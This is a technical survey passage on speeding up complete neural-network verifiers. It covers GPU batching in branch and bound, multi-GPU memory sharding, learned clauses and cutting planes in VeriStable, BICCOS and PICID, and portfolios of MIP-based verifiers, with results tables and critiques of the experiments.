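The small network from the first section had three final subproblems. In each, the upper bound on y replaces h₁ and h₂ with straight lines, whose slopes are (0, ½) when h₁ is inactive, (1, 0) when only h₁ is active, and (1, 1) when both are active. These slopes form a three-row matrix. Multiplying it by the network's weights, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in the three bounds, which are (½, −½), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The constants are 1, 0 and 0, so each bound is at most 2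 and a single multiplication closes all three cases. With 400 subproblems, the matrix would have 400 rows, but the operation would be the same.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a complete verifier built around this operation. The verifier keeps a pool of open subproblems. In each round it takes up to n of them, splits each in two on one neuron, and bounds all the halves in one batch. It discards the halves it has proved and returns the rest to the pool. The best earlier verifiers split one subproblem at a time.

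*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes a similar design that always takes the subproblems with the lowest bounds, which are furthest from being proved. Its batches hold 100 to 1,600 subproblems. When the verifier also updates the limits on the hidden neurons, it batches over the neurons of a layer too, and the GPU computes up to 45,000 bounds at once. VeriStable, the clause-learning verifier by Duong and colleagues, also takes a group of subproblems from its search tree at a time.

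### How much of the speedup comes from batching

Xu and colleagues tested their verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLU neurons, called Base, Wide and Deep. The queries came from earlier work by Lu and Kumar, who had sorted those for Base by difficulty. The baseline chose splits with the BaBSR rule and solved linear programs on one CPU core. The new verifier used the same basic splitting rule but ran on one CPU core and one GPU, with batches of 400 subproblems for Base and 200 for Wide and Deep.

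The lower line under an unstable neuron can have any slope between 0 and 1, so the verifier also runs a few steps of gradient descent to find slopes that tighten the final bound. Xu and colleagues switched off batching and this optimisation separately. The table gives the average wall-clock time per query in seconds, with a one-hour limit.

| Queries | Baseline | Batches, bounds not optimised | Optimised bounds, no batches | Both | Speedup from batches |
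|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 | 8.6 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 | 2.2 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 | 2.0 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 | 3.5 |

The last column compares the verifier with and without batches on the same GPU, using optimised bounds in both cases. On the easy and medium queries, batches of 400 made it about eight times as fast. Xu and colleagues had estimated that a batch of n subproblems could speed up the search by up to n times.

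One reason for the gap is that the batches start almost empty. The search begins with one subproblem, and even if no subproblem closes early, it takes nine rounds of doubling to fill a batch of 400. By then the verifier has split 511 subproblems, and an easy query needed only about 2,600 branches on average. A GPU also does some work in parallel without batches, because bounding even one subproblem involves large matrices.

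The speedups of 2.0 and 2.2 are probably too low, because the slowest queries would have taken longer without batches if they had not been stopped at the time limit. With batches, 13% of the hard queries ran out of time. If each counts as a full hour, they contribute about 470 seconds to the 634-second average, and the other queries took about 190 seconds on average.

Batching did not compensate for loose bounds. On every set of queries, the GPU verifier with unoptimised bounds was slower than one CPU core solving linear programs. A batch of 400 makes up for fewer than nine extra levels of splitting, and loose bounds can easily add more than that.

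Optimised bounds without batches were 2 to 10 times as fast as the baseline, but that comparison combines the effects of a new bounding method and a GPU. Xu and colleagues therefore ran the full verifier on one to eight CPU cores alone. Speed rose less than proportionally with the number of cores, and eight cores were still much slower than the GPU, especially on Wide and Deep. Even one core was much faster than the baseline, so the better bounding method accounts for a good part of the gain.

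### Looser bounds and contradictory splits

Xu and colleagues' GPU verifier needed many more branches than the baseline. On the easy queries, which both solved without timeouts, the baseline averaged 585 branches at 0.89 seconds each, and the GPU verifier averaged 2,589 branches at 0.005 seconds each. Each branch was about 195 times as fast, but the search tree was 4.4 times as large, so the overall speedup was 44. On the medium queries, the tree was 6.3 times as large.

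The optimised bounds can be tighter than those of a linear program, because the optimisation tightens the limits on the hidden neurons along with the final bound, while the linear program keeps them fixed. But this takes many steps, and the verifier allows only ten per batch during the search. Its bounds also leave out part of what a split implies.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, two neurons receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference. The output is always 0, so the property "the output is never negative" holds. Suppose the verifier splits on both neurons and reaches the case where the first is inactive and the second is active. No input fits this case, because x would have to be both negative and non-negative. The verifier sets the first neuron's output to 0 and the second's to x, but does not enforce the conditions on x. It therefore computes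 a lower bound of −1 for −x over the whole range and cannot prove the property for this case.

A linear program would detect the contradiction, so for completeness the verifier falls back on linear programs when the pool reaches 12,000 subproblems, a threshold Xu and colleagues set because of GPU memory. At the baseline's speed of roughly 0.9 seconds per branch, solving 12,000 subproblems on one core would take about three hours. The verifier can shorten this by checking a subproblem's parent whenever the subproblem closes, because closing the parent removes everything below it.

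*Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a way to use the split constraints without a linear program. In the example, the first neuron is inactive, so x is at most 0. For any β ≥ 0, βx is never positive, so adding it to the output −x gives a valid lower bound. The sum is (β − 1)x, and with β = 1 it equals 0 everywhere, which closes the case. The verifier optimizes β and the slopes together by gradient steps, for every subproblem in the batch at once. The method needs only matrix operations, so it runs entirely on the GPU. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes bound propagation with β multipliers as the way to make neuron splits effective.

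Tighter bounds computed on a CPU can still outperform GPU verifiers on some queries. *Fit-LRP* (2026) presents a method that computes the final bound exactly with linear programming, which greatly reduces the number of subproblems in safety proofs for physical control systems. The method has no GPU support because linear programming suits CPUs, but combined with existing tightening and pruning techniques, it can beat the best GPU verifiers on the hardest queries.

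### Memory and idle hardware

The batch size depends mainly on memory. On one 24 GB GPU, the batch sizes in *Beta-CROWN* ranged from 8 to 4,096, depending on the network. Each subproblem in a GPU batch needs its own set of slopes for the unstable neurons, and the verifier may keep a separate set for each bound it computes, whereas a subproblem waiting in Marabou's queue is a short list of constraints.

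*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports the peak memory use of branch and bound on a digit network with 1.5 MB of weights. It was 212 MB with a batch of 512 subproblems and 1,537 MB with a batch of 4,096, so each additional subproblem took about 0.37 MB, a quarter of the size of the network. The slopes accounted for nearly all of the memory.

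GPU batches largely avoid the load-balance problem from the theory section, because every subproblem in a batch needs about the same amount of arithmetic. But the verifier has to finish a round before it can split the results, so the number of rounds is at least the depth of the search tree. A larger batch therefore doesn't help when the tree is deep and only a few subproblems stay open at each level. When few subproblems remain, the verifier in *Beta-CROWN* shrinks its batch, which leaves part of the GPU idle. A CPU worker that runs out of work can pick up a new subproblem as soon as another worker creates one.

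Solvers running on the same machine can slow each other down even when they work on separate queries. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports an experiment on a 20-core machine in which each busy core ran a solver on its own query. The same queries took much less time on average with four cores busy than with sixteen, although each solver used a single thread and did not need to communicate with the others. Asín and colleagues found the same effect in SAT solving. A verifier's speedup on many cores can therefore fall short of the ideal even if it divides the work perfectly.

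### One bound computation on several GPUs

If a network is so large that bounding even one subproblem exceeds a GPU's memory, reducing the batch size does not help. Vorobyov and Ilyushin addressed this with two techniques for training large models. They added both to the software library behind α,β-CROWN and tested them on two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides each matrix multiplication between two GPUs. Each GPU stores half of the weights and half of the matrices used to propagate bounds backwards through the network, and the GPUs add their partial results. On a network with one layer of 262,144 neurons, peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two.

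In deeper networks, however, the method loosens the bounds. To choose its straight lines, the verifier needs limits on the neurons inside the divided part of the network. Computing these accurately would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals there. The same shortcut raised the limit on y from 3 to 4 in the small network of the first section, and the error grows with depth. On digit networks with 256 neurons per layer, the new bounds differed from the single-GPU bounds by about 0.00000006 with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four and by up to 792 with six. The bounds for the deeper networks are still valid, but bounds that loose will rarely prove anything.

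Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of the weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, and the GPUs assemble the full matrix just before using it and delete it afterwards. Every GPU does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical. On networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, peak memory fell by about a third or slightly more, for example from 16.7 GB to 10.2 GB per GPU.

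This saving disappeared in branch and bound, because the slopes use far more memory than the weights. On the digit network with batches of 4,096, peak memory rose from 1,537 MB on one GPU to 1,541 MB on each of two. A large image network from the 2024 verification competition also needed slightly more memory with sharding than without.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory and the accuracy of the bounds, not speed. Sharding the weights across two GPUs should not save time, since both GPUs bound the same subproblems and also have to communicate. In early runs, sharding had an apparent 27-fold advantage because the two versions were doing different amounts of work. The single-GPU version enlarged its batches automatically and pruned subproblems within each round, while the sharded version had both features switched off. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin gave both versions the same fixed batches,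 both processed the same 49,888 subproblems in ten rounds. Other comparisons between GPU verifiers could mislead in the same way if the batch sizes differ.

To save time, each GPU would have to hold the whole network and bound different subproblems, much as the workers do in gg-Marabou. Each GPU would then store slopes only for its share of the batch, but a single subproblem could still be too large for one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave this kind of parallelism to future work, starting with input splitting. Load balance would again be a problem, since one GPU may close its whole share of the tree while another still has thousands of subproblems open, and the GPUs would then have to pass subproblems between them.

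## Experiments on learned clauses and restarts in parallel search

VeriStable (Duong et al., 2024) bounds subproblems in batches, like the GPU verifiers in the previous section, but it also learns clauses that its subproblems can share. It extends NeuralSAT, which searches one subproblem at a time (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023, *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*).

### How VeriStable searches

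VeriStable gives each hidden neuron a Boolean variable that is true when the neuron is active and false when it is inactive. Its initial formula has one clause per neuron, "active or inactive", which is always true. The formula leaves out the network's weights, whereas a SAT solver's formula describes the whole problem. VeriStable's clauses therefore can't force a neuron to be active or inactive until the verifier has closed a subproblem and learned from it.

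Each round starts with up to n open subproblems, which form the beam. VeriStable checks the phases fixed in each one against the learned clauses. If they conflict, it discards the subproblem, and if a clause forces the phase of another neuron, it fixes that phase too. Then it runs bound propagation. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, it closes the subproblem and learns a clause. Otherwise, it picks a neuron to split on and adds both halves to the open subproblems. It pools the clauses from the whole beam and uses them in the next round.

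A sequential SAT solver tries one value of a variable and returns to the other later. VeriStable keeps the branches for both values open, so it never backtracks. Duong and colleagues call this a limited form of parallelism, which avoids having to coordinate workers with unequal jobs.

VeriStable also has a stabilisation step, which tries to fix the phases of neurons without splitting on them. At selected points in the search, it takes up to 64 unstable neurons with a bound close to zero and uses an optimisation solver to tighten their bounds, several neurons at a time. If a lower bound reaches zero, the neuron is always active in that subproblem. The selected neurons have lopsided bounds, and Marabou's polarity rule avoids splitting on such neurons. Marabou's iterative propagation has a similar purpose but runs before the search, while stabilisation also uses the phases that earlier splits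 have fixed.

VeriStable restarts when it has processed too many subproblems or too many remain open. It discards the search tree, keeps the learned clauses, and splits on neurons in a different order. SAT solvers use restarts to escape bad early choices, which cause heavy-tailed running times.

### Two rounds of a small example

Duong and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and outputs y₀ and y₁. The property to prove is that y₀ is always greater than y₁. The verifier subtracts the upper bound on y₁ from the lower bound on y₀, and a positive difference proves the property.

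In the first round no phases are fixed, and the margin is −0.166. In the second layer, neuron n₁₁ has bounds of −0.16 and 0.9. Its lower bound is nearer to zero, so stabilisation raises that bound first. The bound reaches 0, which makes the neuron always active. Neuron n₁₀ has bounds of −0.42 and 0.16, and stabilisation only narrows them to −0.3 and 0.09, so it stays unstable. The margin improves to −0.094, which is still too low to prove the property. VeriStable then splits on n₀₁, a neuron in the first layer.

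The second round bounds both halves together. With n₀₁ inactive, the margin is 0.0001, so the verifier closes that half and learns the clause "n₀₁ is active". With n₀₁ active, the margin is −0.0941, almost the same as before the split. VeriStable splits this half on n₀₀ and closes all the remaining cases after a few more rounds.

The learned clause saves no work here because n₀₁ is already active in the only half still open. The same is true of any clause that only negates the splits leading to a closed subproblem. Any two subproblems in the same tree differ in the phase of at least one neuron, so such a clause already holds in all the others. A clause can prune only if it leaves out some of the splits or the verifier starts a new tree. After a restart, the clause in the example would fix n₀₁ as active from the first round, whatever neuron the verifier split on first.

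A verifier can sometimes learn a shorter clause by tracing a conflict back to its cause, as SAT solvers do. In an example from the NeuralSAT paper, the verifier has made six splits, but the learned clause involves only the third and sixth. The clause therefore also applies in branches where the other four neurons have different phases.

### Switching the parts on and off

Duong and colleagues tested the parts of VeriStable on 51 hard queries about digit networks. All the queries were unsatisfiable, so no run could end early by finding a counterexample by luck. Each query ran for at most 900 seconds of wall-clock time on a machine with 64 CPU cores and one GPU. The published averages count an unsolved query as 900 seconds. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average wall-clock time for solved queries only.

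| Configuration | Solved (of 51) | Average time, all queries (s) | Average time, solved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (NeuralSAT) | 4 | 867 | 484 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 | 333 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 | 220 |
| Parallel search, restarts | 17 | 741 | 423 |
| Parallel search, stabilisation | 38 | 431 | 270 |
| All three | 48 | 330 | 295 |

Restarts without stabilisation added three solved queries but slowed the search considerably. If the 17 solved queries include the same 14 as before, those 14 took at least 320 seconds on average, up from 220, counting the three new ones at the full time limit. Each restart repeats part of the search. With stabilisation, restarts added ten solved queries. They still slowed down the easier queries but helped on roughly the harder half.

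### Why stabilisation needed the beam

With stabilisation, the baseline solved two more queries and the parallel search solved 24 more. Duong and colleagues attribute the larger gain to a narrower tree, since stabilisation leaves fewer neurons to split and a beam of fixed width then covers more of the tree in each round.

With the beam set to 4,000 subproblems, each extra level of the tree takes one more round while fewer than 4,000 subproblems are open. Beyond that, each extra level takes about twice as many rounds as the one before. If no branch closes early, a tree with 10 levels of splits fits within the beam and takes 11 rounds, one with 15 levels has about 65,000 subproblems and takes roughly 30 rounds, and one with 20 levels has about two million and takes roughly 540.

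The time limit also exaggerates the interaction. Suppose a query takes 50,000 seconds, and stabilisation and parallel search each make the verifier ten times as fast. Either technique alone cuts the time to 5,000 seconds and both together cut it to 500, so only the combination solves the query within the 900-second limit. The number of solved queries then jumps even though the two speedups only multiply. In the example above, cutting the tree from 20 levels to 15 helps the sequential verifier proportionally more, because it shortens the sequential search 32-fold but reduces the number of beam rounds only about 19-fold. The sequential search still takes 65,000 steps, which may be too many for the limit. Longer runs would show whether the real speedups do more than multiply.

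### What the ablation does not separate

The choice of queries affects the size of the gains. Duong and colleagues generated 608 queries from 38 networks and 16 properties, then removed those that the rival verifiers α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved within 200 seconds. Of the remaining 90, they dropped 39 that no verifier solved. This filtering is reasonable for studying difficult searches, but it removes queries the rivals solved quickly, so the results are poor evidence that VeriStable outperforms them. It also leaves out easy queries, where stabilisation and restarts would mostly add overhead.

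The baseline was also unusually weak on these networks. VeriStable's "12-fold" improvement is a rise from 4 solved queries to 48. In the 2023 experiments, sequential NeuralSAT solved 58 of 60 hard CIFAR-10 queries within 1,800 seconds each, so the same techniques could have solved at most two more.

Every parallel run used a beam width of 4,000, so the experiment can't show how the speedup grows with beam width or at what point the GPU's memory or the shape of the tree limits it.

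Duong and colleagues also did not run the parallel search without clause sharing. The parallel version both shares clauses and gives the GPU a large batch to bound at once. Given the speedups that Xu and colleagues measured from batching alone, batching could account for the entire increase from 4 solved queries to 14. Sharing probably contributes little within a single tree unless many of the clauses are shorter than the paths that produced them.

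The effect of restarts is better indirect evidence that learned clauses help, because restarting an unsatisfiable query without them discards completed work. In 2023 experiments by Duong and colleagues, NeuralSAT solved 58 of 60 CIFAR-10 queries with both restarts and clause learning, but only 38 with clause learning alone. It restarted at most three times per query, each time after 300 branches or 50 seconds, so it carried forward clauses from at most three short runs. Restarts reduced the median number of splits per query by only 9%, which suggests that most of the gain came from large savings on some queries.

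A different split order alone could also have helped. The 2023 paper suggests that this is unlikely to help verifiers without clause learning, but it includes no test. It is also unclear whether the 2024 baseline used restarts, since the VeriStable paper presents them as an addition to NeuralSAT.

The length of the clauses matters too. On the largest network in the 2023 experiments, with 62,464 neurons, learned clauses contained 16 phases on average. Duong and colleagues point out that one such clause rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of phases, but this is only 1 in 65,536 of all combinations, the same share that the verifier rules out by closing one subproblem after 16 splits.

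*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) learns and manages clauses asynchronously, so the main search doesn't have to wait for clause learning. The paper reports much shorter running times in most cases on the collision-avoidance and digit networks.

According to the 2023 competition report by Brix and colleagues, the NeuralSAT team added the parallel search after that year's entry, along with many other optimisations. NeuralSAT's developers published a new description of the tool in 2025. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) call it state-of-the-art among verifiers that produce checkable proofs, though technical problems meant they could generate its proofs on only one set of benchmarks.

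### Cutting planes from closed subproblems

In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), Zhou, Brix and colleagues turn what a verifier learns from a closed subproblem into a linear inequality, or cutting plane. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. It gives each unstable neuron a number z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. When computing bounds, the verifier lets z take any value from 0 to 1. If it closes the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, it can add the inequality z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 to the whole query.

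The inequality z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 can tighten the bound before the verifier has split on either neuron, whereas the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 3 is active" has no effect until the verifier fixes one of the two as inactive. For example, if the loosest point allowed by the bounds has z₁ = z₃ = 0.4, the inequality excludes it because 0.4 + 0.4 is less than 1. The verifier gives each inequality a multiplier and optimises the multiplier on the GPU, as β-CROWN does for splits.

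Zhou and colleagues point out that a cut containing every split on the path is useless in the same tree, for the reason given above for clauses. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut. It measures how much each split improved the bound, drops the least useful splits (up to half of them), and bounds the subproblem again. If the subproblem still closes, the remaining splits form a stronger cut, which can also prune other branches.

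BICCOS explores the tree breadth-first, because closed subproblems near the root have fewer splits and so produce shorter cuts. All open subproblems use the same set of cuts.

An optional step called multi-tree search grows several shallow trees in parallel, each starting with different splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others and can prune subproblems there even if it has not been shortened. After a few rounds, the verifier keeps the tree it has expanded most often and discards the rest. In SAT terms, this is a short race between different search orders that share clauses.

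Zhou and colleagues ran the verifier with and without cuts on the same kind of machine, with one GPU and the same branching heuristic. The table shows the share of queries the verifier proved on six of their ten query sets and the average number of subproblems it visited on hard queries.

| Query set | Proved, no cuts | Proved, cuts | Proved, cuts and several trees | Subproblems, no cuts | Subproblems, cuts |
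|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 3,145 | 3,331 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 63,810 | 18,614 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 1,566 | 26,609 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 18,106 | 9,804 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 59.5% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 1,886 | 1,465 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2024 | 67.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 907 | 903 |

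Cuts increased the share of proved queries on all ten sets. They could not help this way if they applied only to the subproblems that produced them, so the comparison tests the value of shared information more directly than VeriStable's ablation does. The average number of subproblems fell by 71% on one CIFAR-10 network but rose 17-fold on another. These averages may cover different queries, since the verifier with cuts also solved harder queries that would have timed out without them.

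Growing several trees at once helped much less. It raised the share of proved queries on two of the ten sets, lowered it on four and left it unchanged on four. Zhou and colleagues credit this step with raising the share on CNN-B-Adv to 54.5%, but in their results that figure is for a configuration that can also use cuts from a commercial optimiser. With several trees and no such cuts, the share was 52.5%.

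Multi-tree search added 2 to 10 seconds to a query, and shortening the cuts added 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries. Like stabilisation and restarts, both are therefore worthwhile mainly when the search would otherwise be long.

### Clauses from proofs

BICCOS finds by trial and error which splits it can drop, but a proof of unsatisfiability can show this directly. Marabou could produce such proofs before it had full clause learning, which Wu and colleagues still described as ongoing work at the start of 2024. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) introduced a way to remove unnecessary steps from Marabou's proofs and suggested using the same analysis to derive clauses. PICID, the verifier that Isac and colleagues built on Marabou, derives clauses this way.

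PICID connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL tracks the neuron phases and clauses, and Marabou checks whether the phases are compatible with the network. When they are not, Marabou produces a combination of the network's equations that contradicts the known bounds. PICID then traces each of these bounds back to its source. If a bound came from a split, PICID includes that split in the learned clause. If it came from an intermediate result, PICID analyses the proof of that result in the same way. The clause therefore leaves out splits that the proof never uses.

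Isac and colleagues give an example with three inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, i₁ − i₂) and h₂ = max(0, 2i₂ + i₃). The output is h₂ − h₁, and the question is whether it can be −2 or less. If h₁ is active, it equals i₁ − i₂. Since h₂ is at least 2i₂ + i₃ in either phase, the output is then at least 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁, which is never below −1. The proof doesn't depend on the phase of h₂, so the learned clause is "h₁ is inactive".

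Isac and colleagues report that PICID significantly outperforms an existing verifier and a general-purpose solver that produce proofs in the same format, and that an independent checker accepted over 99% of PICID's proofs. They ran PICID with and without parallel workers to separate the effect of clause learning from that of parallelism. Removing the parallel workers doesn't completely isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID also chooses its splits partly with a heuristic from SAT solving.

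PICID's parallel workers don't share clauses. PICID uses Marabou's Split-and-Conquer mode and creates a new SAT solver for every subproblem, so a worker loses its clauses when it moves on to the next one. Sharing should be possible in principle, because all workers use the same preprocessed query and a variable refers to the same neuron for each of them. A clause learned in one subproblem is valid for every worker if it includes the negations of the splits used in its proof. The remaining difficulty, as usual in SAT solving, is choosing which clauses are worth sending.

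### Reusing conflicts in related queries

Users often give a verifier a series of similar queries about one network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store the combinations of phases that Marabou has ruled out in one query and load them into a SAT solver for later queries. This is valid whenever the later query covers a subset of the earlier query's inputs and looks for a subset of its forbidden outputs. If no input in the larger region can have a given combination of phases and violate the property, no input in the smaller region can either.

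Elsaleh and colleagues store the unshortened list of splits as a clause. Such clauses would prune nothing in the same search tree, but they may be useful in a new query, which builds a new tree much as a restart does.

The first experiment tested the method on finding how far an input can change before a digit classifier's answer changes. Marabou searches for this distance by repeatedly proving or refuting robustness at different radii, and each query reuses conflicts from queries at larger radii. With this reuse, average solving time fell from 316 seconds to 234, a speedup of 1.35, and the number of inputs Marabou finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. Marabou recorded an average of 107 conflicts per input, but these pruned a subproblem or fixed a phase only about eight times.

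The second test used queries about a controller for docking spacecraft. After each timeout, Marabou halved the input region and increased the time limit as in Split-and-Conquer. Ordinary Split-and-Conquer discards the conflicts from a timed-out call, but Marabou reused them in both halves, where they still hold because each half is a subset of the original region. On the 491 queries that needed splitting, average time fell from 84 seconds to 44, a speedup of 1.92, and Marabou solved all 491 instead of 489.

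That speedup is large given that the verifier reused only about eight conflicts per query, with fewer than two effects on the later search. This may be because a single conflict can remove a large part of a search tree. But Elsaleh and colleagues also added a way to keep the encoded network in memory between queries. If the baseline had to rebuild the network after every split, some of the speedup came from avoiding that.

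In the third test, Marabou looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a traffic-sign network's answer. Conflict reuse reduced the average size of these sets only from 849 to 844 pixels. These averages cover only the 70 of 1,000 images that produced conflicts a later query could reuse.

These searches were sequential, so the experiments don't measure sharing between parallel workers. The input-splitting method could easily run in parallel, because each worker would need only a copy of the conflicts from the regions that contain its own. But two workers on opposite halves generally couldn't use each other's conflicts, because a combination of phases that is impossible for inputs in the left half may be possible in the right half. They could share a conflict if its proof didn't use the boundary between the halves.

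## Experiments with portfolios

Any set of verifiers can form a portfolio, whereas clause sharing requires a verifier that learns clauses. A portfolio's gain depends on how well its members complement one another. Researchers have measured this by racing differently configured copies of one verifier and by racing different verifiers. Some have also tried to predict the fastest member and run only that one.

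### Verifiers built on integer programming

Matthias König, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn published the most detailed study in 2022, and König (2025) gives its full results in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. The study used two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus, which translate a query into a mixed-integer program (a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers) and pass it to the optimiser Gurobi.

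Like BICCOS, this translation gives each unstable neuron a variable a for its phase, but here a must be 0 or 1. In the small network from the first section, h₁ has a weighted sum s between −2 and 2, so its constraints are h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ s, h₁ ≤ 2a and h₁ ≤ s + 2(1 − a). These force h₁ to equal s when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. Gurobi then runs its own branch and bound on these variables.

Both verifiers used Gurobi with its default settings. König, Hoos and van Rijn picked 62 settings that affect its speed, such as the rule for choosing the next variable in the simplex method. They used SMAC to search for good configurations (complete choices of values for these settings). SMAC learns to predict running time from the configuration and uses its predictions to decide which one to try next.

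Tuning a single configuration did not significantly reduce the average CPU time. One configuration was 500 times as fast as the default on one query but timed out on another that the default solved.

### Adding configurations one at a time

They therefore turned to Hydra, a 2010 method that builds a portfolio by adding one configuration per round. Hydra scores a candidate by its own running time on queries where it is faster than the current portfolio, and by the portfolio's running time on all others. A candidate is therefore not penalized for being slow on queries that another member already solves quickly.

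Suppose there are four training queries and three candidates with these made-up running times in seconds:

| Query | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 20 |
| 4 | 300 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Total alone | 1,850 | 1,862 | 6,020 |
| Total when racing A | – | 1,550 | 370 |

The portfolio starts empty, so in the first round Hydra compares the totals and picks A. In the second round, adding B would improve only query 3, and only slightly. C is by far the worst configuration on its own, but it solves query 3 in 20 seconds, so Hydra adds C.

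Racing A and C on two cores uses 740 seconds of CPU time, while A alone uses 2.5 times as much. Racing A and B would use 3,100 seconds, more than A alone, although it would save wall-clock time. König, Hoos and van Rijn wanted to reduce CPU time, so they dropped any configuration that did not reduce the portfolio's total on a separate set of validation queries.

Tuning each portfolio took four rounds, each with two 24-hour runs of SMAC, for a total of 192 hours. It used 92 training and 92 validation queries for each digit network, but only ten of each for collision avoidance.

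### How much CPU time the portfolios saved

The final portfolios contained four configurations for MIPVerify on the digit network with 500 hidden neurons and two in every other case. Each configuration had one core. The 500-neuron network was trained to resist small changes to the image. The other digit network has 1,024 hidden neurons.

Every version of a verifier had the same CPU time budget per query, however many cores it used. The budget was 38,400 seconds for MIPVerify and 14,400 seconds for Venus. The MIPVerify default therefore had 20 minutes on 32 cores, and the portfolio had 160 minutes on four cores. The published averages count a timeout as ten times the budget, a common penalty in research on solver tuning.

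| Verifier and queries | Cores, default / portfolio | Timeouts, default / portfolio | Average penalised CPU time, default / portfolio (s) | Gain | Gain if a timeout counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, 500 neurons | 32 / 4 | 21.29% / 14.96% | 39,772 / 8,478 | 4.7 | at least 2.4 |
| MIPVerify, 500 neurons | 4 / 4 | 17.74% / 14.96% | 22,065 / 8,478 | 2.6 | at least 1.6 |
| MIPVerify, 500 neurons | 1 / 4 | 17.66% / 14.96% | 20,117 / 8,478 | 2.4 | at least 1.2 |
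| MIPVerify, 1,024 neurons | 1 / 2 | 1.57% / 1.38% | 2,969 / 1,844 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| Venus, 500 neurons | 1 / 2 | 9.76% / 6.10% | 6,534 / 636 | 10.3 | about 3 |
| Venus, 1,024 neurons | 2 / 2 | 1.63% / 0.58% | 1,975 / 272 | 7.26 | 3.4 |
| Venus, collision avoidance | 2 / 2 | 1.75% / 1.17% | 1,314 / 443 | 2.97 | 1.2 |

Switching off Gurobi's multithreading accounts for a factor of 2 in the 4.7-fold gain for MIPVerify, and the portfolio accounts for the other factor of 2.4. By default, Gurobi uses every available core, and on 32 cores it needed twice as much CPU time as on one. A user with 32 idle cores might still prefer the default, since it never took more than 20 minutes on a query.

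The tenfold penalty for timeouts also has a large effect on the averages. On collision avoidance, the default timed out on three queries and the portfolio on two. The averages leave out the two queries that neither solved, so the difference is one timeout in 169 queries. Counted as 144,000 seconds, that query accounts for 852 of the 1,314 seconds in the default's average. On the remaining queries the two were nearly equal. The last column of the table, calculated from the published numbers of timeouts, shows how much each gain shrinks without the penalty.

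That calculation depends on which queries the averages cover. According to the study's introduction, the averages for the 500-neuron network exclude queries that no baseline solved. According to its results section, they also include queries that only the portfolio solved, and the last column follows this second description.

The gains for Venus may not come from complementary configurations alone. König, Hoos and van Rijn switched off Venus's own cutting planes in the portfolio so that Hydra could tune Gurobi's instead, but they did not report results for Venus with only that change. On the 500-neuron network, they also had no recommended settings for Venus and compared the portfolio with Venus's defaults.

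### Predicting the fastest configuration

Running only the configuration predicted to be fastest would avoid the extra CPU time of a race, but a wrong prediction can waste the entire time limit. Kareem (2023) tested this approach in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, using the running times of the four MIPVerify configurations on the 500-neuron network.

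The configurations complemented one another, but the best one alone achieved 87% of their combined improvement over the default in solved queries. Given 9,600 seconds on one core, the default left 2,658 of the 10,000 queries unsolved, the best single configuration left 1,650, and all four together left 1,496. Even with four times as much CPU time, the default left 1,766 unsolved, more than the best configuration left after 9,600 seconds.

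This fits poorly with the finding that no single configuration significantly improved on the default, possibly because Kareem's best configuration was chosen using results from all 10,000 queries, while SMAC had only 92 to learn from. Nobody reported running that configuration for the portfolio's full 38,400 CPU seconds, which would have shown whether the portfolio was a better use of that time.

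To predict the fastest configuration, Kareem extracted hundreds of features from each integer program, including its size, its bounds and how far a solver got in a short trial run. AutoFolio, a tool that chooses and tunes its own prediction method, then learned to pick a configuration based on these features.

In all six variants of the experiment, the selector was slower on average than always running the best single configuration. The closest variant averaged 16,503 seconds per query, compared with 16,483 for the best single configuration and 14,831 for the virtual best solver, with timeouts again counted ten times. The selector picked the fastest configuration at most 32% of the time, while always picking the one that was fastest most often would have been right 33% of the time.

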